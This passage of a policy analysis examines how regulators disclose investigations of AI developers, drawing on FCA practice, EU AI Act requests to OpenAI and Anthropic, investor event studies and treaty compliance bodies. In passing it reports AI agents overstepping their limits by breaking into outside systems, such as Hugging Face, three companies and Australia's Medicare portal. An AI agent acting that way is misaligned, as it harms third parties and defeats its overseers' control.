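The last row covers few cases, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Between April 2023 and November 2024, the FCA opened investigations into only 15 regulated firms, and some of the unfinished ones could still end without action. The higher percentages may also be misleading, because the FCA was clearing a backlog. FStech's *FCA ‘closes 100 investigations’ without taking further action*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the FCA abandoned 91 investigations in the two years to March 2025.

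An authority may close a case because it has too little evidence or prefers to spend its money on something else, so closing a case does not prove that the firm was innocent. This is awkward for a firm the authority has already named, which is left without a finding either way.

The length of an investigation also matters. Cases the FCA closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average. If it had named those firms at the start, an innocent firm would typically have spent three and a half years under public suspicion. Five newer investigations took less than 16 months, but that is still a long time for an AI developer, whose model may be obsolete by then.

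No comparable figures exist for the AI Act, because the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings under it by early December 2026. If the AI Office uses its requests for information to discard weak cases before opening proceedings, the share of proceedings it closes without action could be much lower than the FCA's.

### How the European Commission announces cases

The European Commission routinely names the company when it announces formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, a practice the FCA decided against. The Commission named Meta in April 2024, before reaching even preliminary findings.

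The European Commission also names firms when it opens competition cases. In December 2025 it announced an investigation into whether Meta's new policy for WhatsApp unfairly shut out rival AI chatbots. Business Day's *EU launches competition probe into Meta over use of AI in WhatsApp* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that the conduct might break competition rules "if proven". But the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, spoke of stopping dominant firms from "abusing their power", which sounds less neutral. WhatsApp called the claims "baseless". Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported the case before the announcement, so a policy of announcing investigations evidently doesn't prevent leaks.

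Meta has the money and lawyers to defend itself in public for years, whereas the FCA had to consider small advisory firms that might not survive the first month of a public investigation. The leading AI developers have resources much closer to Meta's, although the AI Act also applies to smaller model makers.

### The first requests under the AI Act

The Commission has been more reserved under the AI Act. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information. Mondaq reports that one set concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks about compliance.

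The public learned more from speeches and the press in the months that followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did or said | What the press added |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Sent the first requests, without naming the recipients of the safety questions | – |
| 9 October | Said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models | – |
| 14 October | Said that requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use | Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic |
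| 4 December | Said that it had only sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies | Bloomberg reported plans for formal proceedings |

Accounts of the October speeches differ. Punto Informatico wrote that the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the two companies were under investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes the speech and says she did not name the companies in it. Constantin's account is probably more reliable on this point because it links to the published text.

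Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified this. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

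Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the proceedings to open in December or January and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's public answer was accurate, but it named both companies and left open whether proceedings would follow. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore received much of the publicity of a formal case without the Commission officially stating what it suspected.

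### American inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also lost control of when its inquiry became public. The *New York Post* first reported that the agency was investigating AI companies. An FTC official then confirmed the inquiry to Reuters, which published *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks.

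Members of Congress usually conduct their inquiries in the open. Senator Josh Hawley began one in September into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Casar's letter to Anthropic listed the questions he thought the company had failed to answer. A regulator that received the same incomplete answers would normally have kept them confidential while it asked for more.

When Congress investigates a developer openly, voters and other developers can follow the dispute. But Congress doesn't decide whether the developer broke the law, as an enforcement proceeding eventually should, so a company that answers every question satisfactorily may never receive a public statement saying so. Politicians also gain attention from accusing well-known companies, and may lose interest once news coverage fades.

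### Whether leaks are worse than announcements

A leak can treat a firm less fairly than an announcement. The firm may have no time to prepare a reply, whereas the FCA's revised plan would normally have given it at least twelve business days. A leak may also make it unclear what stage the case has reached. Punto Informatico's headline described the requests for information as the start of an investigation, while the Commission still insisted in December that it had only sent requests. The Commission's rules don't require it to announce a decision not to open proceedings, and many readers will remember only that a case was coming.

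Leaks also let the source choose what the public hears. Someone who wants the Commission to act might reveal its plan to make it harder to abandon, while an opponent might reveal it to provoke a reaction from the US government. Nobody outside the conversation can tell what Bloomberg's sources wanted.

Even so, official silence can protect innocent firms if enough cases stay secret. Suppose a leak costs an innocent firm 240, because it comes without caveats, while an announcement costs 200. Silence is then better for such firms on average unless more than 83% of cases leak. The share that leaks is probably far lower for obscure companies. For OpenAI and Anthropic it may be close to 83%, since the press found out about both the European and the American inquiries. Neither share can be measured, because nobody can count the inquiries that never leaked.

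If an authority confirmed accurate leaks, journalists could test any rumour by asking about it, and a refusal to confirm would start to look like a denial. Many respondents to the FCA's consultation raised a related concern and asked it not to treat a media enquiry as a reason to speak. Under the final policy, the FCA can confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has disclosed, but not one that only a newspaper has reported.

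With the leading AI developers, the authority would probably do better to announce formal proceedings promptly, describe the suspected breach in conditional terms, and publicise the closure just as widely if the case fails. Requests for information are a weaker sign of wrongdoing, so the authority could publish their number and subject without naming the developers. Announcing formal cases promptly would not stop leaks, but journalists would have less to gain from revealing a case a few days early.

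The additional harm from naming a developer also depends on what the public already knows. OpenAI and Anthropic had described their break-ins in detail before the Commission sent its first requests, so an official announcement would add a legal accusation to known facts. In the case of the late laboratory test, an announcement would reveal the alleged failure itself, so an authority should want stronger evidence before making one.

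### Whether firms that came forward were investigated first

Developers might conclude from the European inquiries that disclosing failures leads to investigation. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, and by October it was under investigation. Google disclosed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked, and the press has not reported a comparable inquiry into them. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech of 9 October, so the Commission knew about them.

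The Commission did not identify the recipients of its August questions on safety, so Google may have been among them. The incidents also differed in seriousness. The attack on Hugging Face would have attracted attention however it became public, and OpenAI was not the first to disclose it. With so few companies to compare, no one can separate the effect of disclosing an incident from the effect of what each company had done.

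Two other facts suggest that staying quiet does not protect companies from scrutiny. The second set of August requests went to companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have caused the inquiry.

If developers expect the authority to name them when it opens proceedings, they have as much reason not to report their own failures as if it named them in its final decision. An authority that wants both early announcements and voluntary reports would therefore have to omit the names of firms that report themselves from its opening announcements too, unless it finds that they left something important out of their reports.

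## How investors, customers and competitors respond

Publicity costs a developer money only if investors, customers or staff respond to it. The running example uses an invented figure of 200 for this reputational loss, twice the ordinary fine. Economists can estimate the real loss for listed companies from their share prices.

### How an event study measures reputational loss

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that the wider market would lead one to expect. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

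AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the share's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading, add up the abnormal returns over a few days, and subtract any fine and compensation. They treat what remains as the reputational loss.

Suppose a software company worth $10 billion must pay a fine of $40 million and compensation of $60 million. Its share price usually moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%, and α is zero. Over the three days around the announcement, the market rises by 0.5%, so the share price should rise by 0.6%. It falls by 2.4% instead, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $300 million. The payments account for $100 million of that, which leaves a reputational loss of $200 million.

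This figure measures what investors expect, and customers may behave differently. The method also works only if the news is a surprise, because investors who have read a leak will already have sold.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news about one company can move its whole industry, including the index that researchers use for comparison. Suppose the researchers in the example use an index of AI companies, and the bad news pushes that index down by 1%. They would then expect the share price to fall by 1.2%, and would estimate the abnormal return at −1.2% instead of −3%. After subtracting the payments, they would estimate a reputational loss of only $20 million.

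### Wrongs to customers and wrongs to outsiders

The secrecy of British financial regulators once allowed a fairly clean test of how investors respond to enforcement. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, normally announced a case only when it had finished, together with the penalty, so investors learned everything at once. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 341 cases announced by the authority and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and 2011. It excluded cases against individuals and unlisted firms, and cases in which a leak or other news could have moved the share price, which left 40.

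| Share of the firm's market value | All 40 cases | 26 wrongs to customers or investors | 14 wrongs to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 1.41% | 2.31% | None detected |

On average, firms lost about nine times as much in reputation as they paid in fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. But the whole loss came from cases that harmed customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable mortgage investments. When a firm had failed to check for money laundering or manipulated a market, its share price did not fall detectably, even though the average fine was higher. Armour and colleagues explain that customers and investors who learn that a firm has cheated people like them will demand better terms or go elsewhere, which people who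 have never dealt with the firm can't do.

The sample is small, and 29 of the 40 firms were financial companies. When the researchers put back most of the cases they had excluded for leaks or competing news, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. Leaks and competing announcements are very common in news about AI developers, so a real effect could easily go undetected there.

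In the running example, if the developer suffers no reputational loss, the expected penalty for skipping the safety test falls from 90 to 30, well below the gain of 60. The authority would then need a fine of more than 200 to deter the developer. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Armour, Mayer and Polo likewise concluded from their results that penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

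Many of the AI failures that most concern regulators harm outsiders rather than the developer's customers. For example, the Australian government was not a customer for the agent that entered its Medicare portal. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons, anyone could be a victim. A chatbot that gives paying customers false tax advice is closer to the cases that damaged British firms' reputations.

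The British results may still understate what AI developers would lose. Ordinary savers learn little about the safety of their accounts from a bank's failure to stop money laundering, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's server might also break into a customer's. A hospital considering that agent has good reason to reconsider. Investors may also expect a serious break-in to bring new regulation. Neither point applies much to the late laboratory test, which found no fault in the product.

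### What investors learn about AI incidents

Companies rarely tell investors about particular AI failures in their securities filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents from a public database built from media reports and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

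Only seven incidents, or 2.3%, were identifiable. The filings described four of them specifically and mentioned the other three only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278 incidents, the company had published a general warning about a similar technology or harm, and for 22 there was nothing related. Only 84 of the general warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm.

General Motors accounted for three of the seven incidents, Meta for two, and Tesla and Zillow for one each. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise. Most of the others involved legal proceedings. None of the 57 errors by generative AI appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other content. Companies apparently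 mention an incident in their filings once it has cost them a lot of money or led to legal proceedings.

Chincholikar and Chawla don't claim that any company broke the law, because a company has to disclose only what matters to its investors. They also left out earnings calls, company websites and most press releases. They took the incidents from news coverage, so attentive investors could have known about many of them. The true count could be as low as five, because a second coder classified all three of the legal cases differently.

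In their November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had at least warned of the kind of harm that later occurred. Companies had done so in 45% of the 1,901 incidents. In 50%, the company did not disclose that kind of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The share of incidents missing from filings fell quickly, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But even a vague sentence about a company's AI in general could count as a warning.

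Companies also differed widely in how often they had warned of the relevant risk before an incident: Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents, Meta for 41%, Apple for 17% (12 of 72) and Amazon for 5% (8 of 150). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single AI failure may be too small to matter to investors in companies as large as Apple and Amazon. If they are right, investors will put little pressure on the largest developers unless a failure is enormous or part of a pattern.

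A warning may also soften the market's response. Jiang and others, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already priced in the risk, or companies that give warnings may be better prepared. Either way, companies have a reason to publish broad warnings about everything their AI might do. Such warnings cost almost nothing and might reduce reputational loss without making products safer.

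### Developers that are private or about to list

A private developer has no daily share price, so an event study can't directly measure what OpenAI or Anthropic lost because of the disclosures of July 2026. Each funding round sets a valuation, but it reflects months of news about revenue, new models and competitors as well as any safety failure. Prospective investors can ask about failures before they buy, but the answers usually stay confidential.

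Researchers could instead study listed companies that supply, partly own or compete with a private developer. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) used this approach to study news about what AI agents could do, including an announcement by Anthropic in January 2026. Around a later event on 24 February, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology threatened most directly. The paper calls these results exploratory. Trading rose almost as much in the comparison group as among the service companies, so heavy trading alone is weak evidence of which firms the news affected. The approach would also be hard to apply to safety failures, because a supplier's loss may bear little relation to the developer's.

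Alphabet is publicly traded, so researchers can examine how its share price moved around the news that Gemini had broken into three companies. But Alphabet is so large that even a real loss of business could be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in the price. Cancelled contracts, lost renewals and higher insurance premiums would be better evidence than the share price, which can only suggest whether customers left.

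A US stock market listing makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent about its failures. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that companies' annual reports are legally binding, and that false or incomplete statements in them can lead to SEC action, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in the 2024 financial year. A company can also face legal action for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. A developer would take a similar risk if it told investors only that its agents "could" act outside their limits when they had already escaped.

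A developer preparing to go public has reason to find and disclose its failures before selling shares, because buyers of newly issued shares can sue over important omissions from the offering documents. But bad news just before the sale lowers the share price, which gives the developer a reason not to search its old records thoroughly.

So far, companies face a greater legal threat for exaggerating what their AI can do than for staying silent about its safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*, the SEC's actions in 2025 concerned companies that had overstated their AI's capabilities, and lawsuits over AI disclosures remained limited. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to specify which AI incidents are important enough to report, such as systematic model failures,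 major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. These incidents mostly affect the company and its customers, so an AI agent's attack on an outsider might still go unreported if it did the developer little harm.

### Whether rivals gain or lose

Bad news about one company can lower or raise the value of its competitors. Customers and investors may suspect that the whole industry has the same fault, which lowers the value of every company in it. Or customers may switch from the company that failed to a rival, whose value then rises. An event study of the rivals measures only the net result, so a finding of no change could mean that two large effects cancelled out.

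*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), a small study of AI incidents at five American firms, found that the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. This suggests that investors became suspicious of other firms too. The study calls for caution, however, because it puts the average loss at the five firms at 21%, which is hard to believe as the effect of a typical AI incident. With so few firms, one company that was already in trouble could produce most of that average.

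Whether an AI developer's failure hurts or helps its rivals probably depends on the cause. OpenAI's disclosure in July cast suspicion on other companies that trained agents in similar ways, and Anthropic soon searched its own records and found that the suspicion was justified. That left fewer alternatives for customers who wanted a developer with no break-ins. But a late laboratory test results from one company's decision to release a model early, so a rival that had waited for its own laboratory's test could advertise this and win customers.

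Switching also takes effort. A business that has built its software around one model must test a replacement, rewrite instructions and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Some customers will therefore stay with a developer they trust less, and the developer's revenue will understate the damage to its reputation.

### When a trade-secret claim is sound

Competitors learn about more than safety from published failures. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack, it also revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A full account of an escaped agent might describe how the developer trains its models, which tools it gives them and how its monitoring works, which could save a rival months of research.

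A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and the detailed design of a monitoring system can easily qualify. The date on which a developer discovered a break-in usually doesn't, because competitors couldn't use it to build a better product. The developer may still lose customers if the date is published, but they would leave because of how it behaved, not because a rival had used its work.

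Authorities can therefore ask what a competitor would do with each piece of information. In the late-test case, the laboratory's methods might deserve protection, but the release date and the date the laboratory finished would not.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, an American agency that wants to withhold a company's commercial information from a freedom of information request no longer has to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. It matters more whether the company customarily keeps the information private. This favours secretive companies, because their own habits help to establish that the information is confidential.

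### The dispute over vehicle crash data

Confidentiality claims become difficult when the same facts interest both competitors and customers, as with automated vehicles. Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver-assistance systems. It publishes the data but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

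Tesla has claimed confidentiality for its written accounts of crashes, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has generally let the public read its accounts. Without them, a reader may be unable to tell whether a car drove into a cyclist or was standing still when another driver hit it.

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA to obtain withheld crash information. In 2025 Tesla argued in that case that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its system worked. That concern is plausible, but people choosing a car or deciding whether to trust a software update would want to make the same comparison. The authority therefore has to consider how much the public needs the information as well as what competitors could do with it. Publishing the version number and a short account of the crash would reveal the system's performance without revealing how Tesla built it.

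NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes, up from one, and no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed. The changes reduce paperwork, and the longer deadline may make first reports more accurate. But the towing change also removes some less serious crashes from the public record, including some in which the fault that wrecked a car could kill someone next time. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the systems became safer.

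The published totals can also mislead. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on drivers' complaints, so better detection makes it look worse. A newspaper that printed only the totals would also shame a company with 40 crashes in 40 million miles more than one with 10 crashes in 2 million miles, although the second company's cars crash five times as often per mile.

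### The cost of disclosing first

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to disclose a failure that their rivals may share. Suppose two developers' agents have the same hidden flaw. A developer that discloses it pays no fine, but loses 200 in reputation if it discloses alone. If both disclose, each loses only 60, because customers have less reason to switch. A developer that stays silent while its rival discloses gains 80 from the rival's departing customers, but still faces the expected penalty of 90 from the running example.

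| One developer's result | Its rival discloses | Its rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| It discloses | −60 | −200 |
| It stays silent | 80 − 90 = −10 | −90 |

Each developer does better by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and expect to lose 90 each, although each would lose only 60 if both disclosed. Neither can reach that better result alone, which is an argument for requiring all developers to disclose the same kinds of failure by the same deadline. Developers might welcome such a rule if they trusted the authority to enforce it against their competitors.

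The first disclosure can also give other developers more reason to disclose, because journalists, victims and authorities start looking for similar cases. If the chance of detection rises above about 47%, a developer whose rival has disclosed does better by disclosing too. This may help explain why Anthropic searched its records and disclosed its break-ins so soon after OpenAI's statement. A rival's disclosure doesn't always have this effect, however, as Google stayed silent for longer.

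It is uncertain how much a company loses by being the first to disclose a failure. Amir and his colleagues found that companies that disclosed cyberattacks at once lost little, but these companies tended to disclose the milder attacks. OpenAI's experience is also a poor test, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

An authority can reduce the disadvantage by asking every developer the same questions at once and publishing the answers together. It should also publish how many records each developer searched and how much its agents were used, since readers can't compare developers by incident counts alone.

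## How international bodies handle violations, in public and in private

A developer may keep quiet about a failure its rivals share, because the first to disclose it loses the most. Similarly, a government that admits breaching a treaty may lose trade or standing while other signatories say nothing about their own breaches.

The five bodies below combine secrecy and publicity in different ways when they handle violations. They all supervise governments, not companies. If an AI agreement worked the same way, the international body would normally treat a developer's failure as a failure by the government that should have prevented it.

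### Ozone: a procedure for states that report themselves

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) describes three ways to raise a case about a country's failure to comply. Another country can send a written complaint with supporting evidence to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The Secretariat can raise a case itself if it notices a possible breach while preparing its report on countries' data. A country that can't comply despite its best efforts can also report itself and explain why.

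When one country complains about another, the Secretariat sends the accused country a copy within two weeks and normally gives it three months to reply. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten countries that the treaty's parties elect for two years. The accused country may take part in the discussion, but no country involved in the case may help write the recommendation. The committee tries to find an amicable solution and reports to the Meeting of the Parties, where all the parties decide what to do. Anyone may read the committee's report, which leaves out information that countries gave in confidence.

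The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's published *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) names each country under review and gives its figures, but usually doesn't say which committee member asked a question. It covers a July meeting in Bangkok, which officials from UN agencies and the treaty's aid fund attended alongside the ten members. Israel's two representatives took part only while presenting their own case, and the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the others discussed those countries' late data.

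Israel had reported itself for consuming 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, in 2024, when its limit was 1.60. (These tonnes are weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.) In September 2025 it explained that it had needed HCFCs for defence and health services during the war. An emergency order had lifted its import limits for these uses in November 2023. The committee asked for a plan by 31 March 2026, and Israel sent one on 30 March. In July an Israeli official told the committee that consumption had fallen to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, well below that year's limit. The committee then drafted a decision for the parties' November meeting in Kigali. In the draft, it named Israel, recorded the breach, expressed appreciation for Israel's explanation and plan, and warned of trade measures if Israel failed to return to compliance.

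Israel suffered little for confessing, but it probably would have gained little by staying silent. Countries must report their consumption every year, so an honest report would have revealed the excess anyway. AI developers file no such annual figures on late laboratory tests.

Poorer countries have another reason to come forward, because the treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for much of their compliance work. The fund has approved about $2.1 million for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which exceeded its limit for another group of refrigerants in 2024. The country first proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties rejected that as too slow, and it then submitted a plan for 2027. At Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

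North Korea's case went less smoothly. The Montreal Protocol Meeting of the Parties' *Decision XXVI/15* records that the fund had approved $22.9 million to help the country comply. After exceeding its limits in 2019, North Korea promised to cut its HCFC consumption to 58.00 weighted tonnes in 2021 and 33.20 in 2023. It reported 58.03 tonnes in 2021 and 57.76 in 2023. The parties warned it three times, and in November 2025 they suspended its trade in HCFCs with other members through *Decision XXXVII/12*. This was the first time they had used their most severe category of measure. There was little trade to stop, since no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and blamed UN sanctions for cutting off the technical help it needed.

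The finding against North Korea was based on the country's own figures. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a Secretariat official said that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so.

Scientists can partly check countries' reports by measuring the atmosphere, but the parties have been reluctant to name anyone on that evidence. At the meeting that suspended North Korea's trade, they also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Atmospheric measurements suggested emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than countries' reports and expert estimates could explain. One delegation wanted experts to give more detail on a discrepancy in eastern China that began around 2015. Others objected to mentioning a region, and negotiators removed the reference, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*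 (2025).

The parties had some reason for caution, because a discrepancy in the atmosphere doesn't prove that a particular government broke a rule. But they named a country when the evidence came from its own reports and declined to name a region when the evidence came from outsiders. If an AI body did the same, a developer's government might decide that it was safer to report nothing.

### Nuclear safeguards: confidential inspections and a political vote

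Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check the declarations. The agency's own staff usually start a case, for example when samples or records don't match what a country has declared. Plant designs and detailed inspection results stay confidential. The director general summarises the findings for the Board of Governors, 35 countries that meet in private.

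If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute provides for the Board to report this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Unlike the agency, the Security Council can impose sanctions. Inspectors supply the facts, but the governments on the Board vote on whether to call them a violation and when to report it.

The agency's dispute with Iran concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate (IAEA, 2025). On 31 May 2025 the director general sent member states a long report on the unanswered questions, and on 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Diplomats at the closed meeting said 19 countries voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained (MyJoyOnline).

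Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to DW. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran's later actions therefore can't show how a government normally reacts to a public finding. One later episode is a little more informative. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding cooperation, and Iran cancelled the agreement in response (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

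The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after its finding. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* notes that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The delay gave governments time to bargain over the consequences without hiding the finding, which had been public since June 2025.

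The IAEA's reports to its members often don't stay confidential for long. On 13 November 2026 it sent them a confidential report warning that it still could not inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters saw the report that day, according to *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026). The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it said was the full text. A report from September 2025 is marked "For official use only" but is available on the agency's own website.

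A report that goes to dozens of governments is hard to keep secret, since at least one of them will usually gain from a leak. An AI body could expect anything it circulated widely to leak too, so it could protect a description of an unrepaired security flaw only by leaving it out.

The November report also contains a finding that the public could easily misread. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification and isn't evidence that Iran diverted anything. An AI inspector who had been refused access to a developer's records would face the same difficulty, because many readers would take the failure to check them as proof of the developer's guilt.

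### The Aarhus Convention: complaints from anyone

The Aarhus Convention gives people in its member countries the right to get environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Its Compliance Committee has nine members who serve independently of their governments. Countries can bring a case against one another or against themselves, and the secretariat can refer one, as under the ozone treaty. But Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* lists a fourth route, a complaint from a member of the public.

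The committee first decides whether to admit the complaint. Members may do this by email but must record the result in their next meeting report, according to UNECE (2005), the UN regional commission that runs the convention. The committee then asks the government to reply and may hold a hearing. It posts the complaint and reply online and lets outsiders attend the hearing, but deliberates in private. It can also withhold the name of a complainant who fears retaliation. This confidentiality protects the accuser and leaves the accused exposed, the reverse of what supporters of self-reporting want.

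The committee publishes findings on whether the government complied and what it should change. The findings become a decision of the treaty's members only if the Meeting of the Parties endorses them. The parties can then give advice, issue a warning or, in serious cases, suspend some of the country's rights under the convention.

The public has used the procedure much more than governments have. Governments have rarely brought cases against each other to the committee, though Romania did so in 2004, when it alleged that Ukraine had not informed people early enough about a canal in the Danube Delta. Complaints from the public had led to more than 90 findings by 2025, according to Bechtel (2025). Bechtel, a lawyer at the campaign group ClientEarth, also calls the committee overburdened.

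The procedure is slow, partly because complainants often go to their own courts first. Opponents of a British high-speed railway lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2014, then complained to the committee about the UK and the European Union. ClientEarth reports that the committee cleared the EU in June 2017.

An AI version could still help where governments prefer to ignore violations. Suppose a country has promised to make its developers finish outside safety tests before release, but takes no action against the developer that released its model nine days early. An employee or a campaign group could complain about the government, which would have to answer in public. But the complainant would first need to know about the early release, whereas someone denied a document about a canal already knows that she didn't receive it.

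### The Financial Action Task Force: a private warning before a public list

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries and international organisations visit a country, examine its laws and judge how well they work in practice. The task force's members discuss each assessment in private and then publish it, so the public learns about the weaknesses of every country reviewed, including those that do fairly well.

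Countries with poor results usually get about a year to improve before the members decide whether to list them. The members make these decisions at closed meetings three times a year and publish the results immediately. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to a plan for fixing their weaknesses. The "black list" names countries, such as North Korea and Iran, that the task force considers a serious danger to the financial system. The task force asks governments to make banks check transactions with black-listed countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take stronger measures.

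The task force can't fine anyone, so it relies on banks and governments to act on its lists, which they can do only if the lists are public. A country leaves the grey list after it has completed its plan and assessors have confirmed this on a visit. The published plan lets outsiders follow the country's progress, and *Embedded Assessments* recommends letting them follow AI developers' repairs in much the same way.

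The private year before listing may be the most useful feature for an AI authority to copy. A developer could use that year to fix its release process and avoid being listed. But a private year would be a poor way to handle an agent that was still breaking into servers.

### World Trade Organization disputes: a public accusation and closed hearings

Only governments can start a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so a company harmed by an illegal tariff has to persuade its government to complain. The complaining government formally asks the other for consultations, and the WTO publishes the request. The public therefore learns which country is accused before anyone has examined the evidence. Britain's financial regulator could not persuade its industry to accept such early naming for firms.

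The consultations themselves are confidential. If they don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three experts. The two governments, and others with a substantial interest, argue before the panel in private. But the governments may publish their own arguments, and in some disputes they have agreed to let the public watch. The panel shows the two sides a draft and later publishes its ruling, with reasons.

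If the accused country loses, it must change its rules within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the complainant can seek compensation or permission to retaliate, for example with higher tariffs. But since December 2019, the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases. Unless the two governments have agreed on a substitute, the loser can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The public can still read the ruling, but its publication doesn't give the winner any right to retaliate.

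### Why the bodies mix open and closed stages

| Body | Who can start a case | Who attends | What the public can read | When the public learns the country's name | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol committee | Another country, the Secretariat or the country itself | Committee members, UN agencies and invited countries | The committee's report and the parties' decision | When the committee reports | Aid, a warning or suspended trade |
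| IAEA | Mainly the agency's staff | Governments | Resolutions and many reports, sometimes through leaks | Often long before a finding | Referral to the Security Council |
| Aarhus committee | Other countries, the country itself, the secretariat or anyone in the public | Anyone, except during deliberations | The complaint, the reply and the findings | When the committee posts the complaint | Advice, a warning or suspended rights |
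| Financial Action Task Force | Assessors, through regular reviews | Governments and international organisations | The assessments and the lists | When the assessment appears; the list follows later | Closer checks by banks, or stronger measures |
| WTO | Another government | The disputing governments and interested third countries, unless the parties open the hearing | The request for consultations and the ruling | At the start | Changed rules, compensation or retaliation |

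These bodies tend to work in private while they need something from the accused country. The IAEA needs to inspect nuclear plants, and no government would allow that if the agency published their designs. The ozone committee needs an honest explanation of what went wrong. A government may also find it easier to give way in private consultations than in front of its voters.

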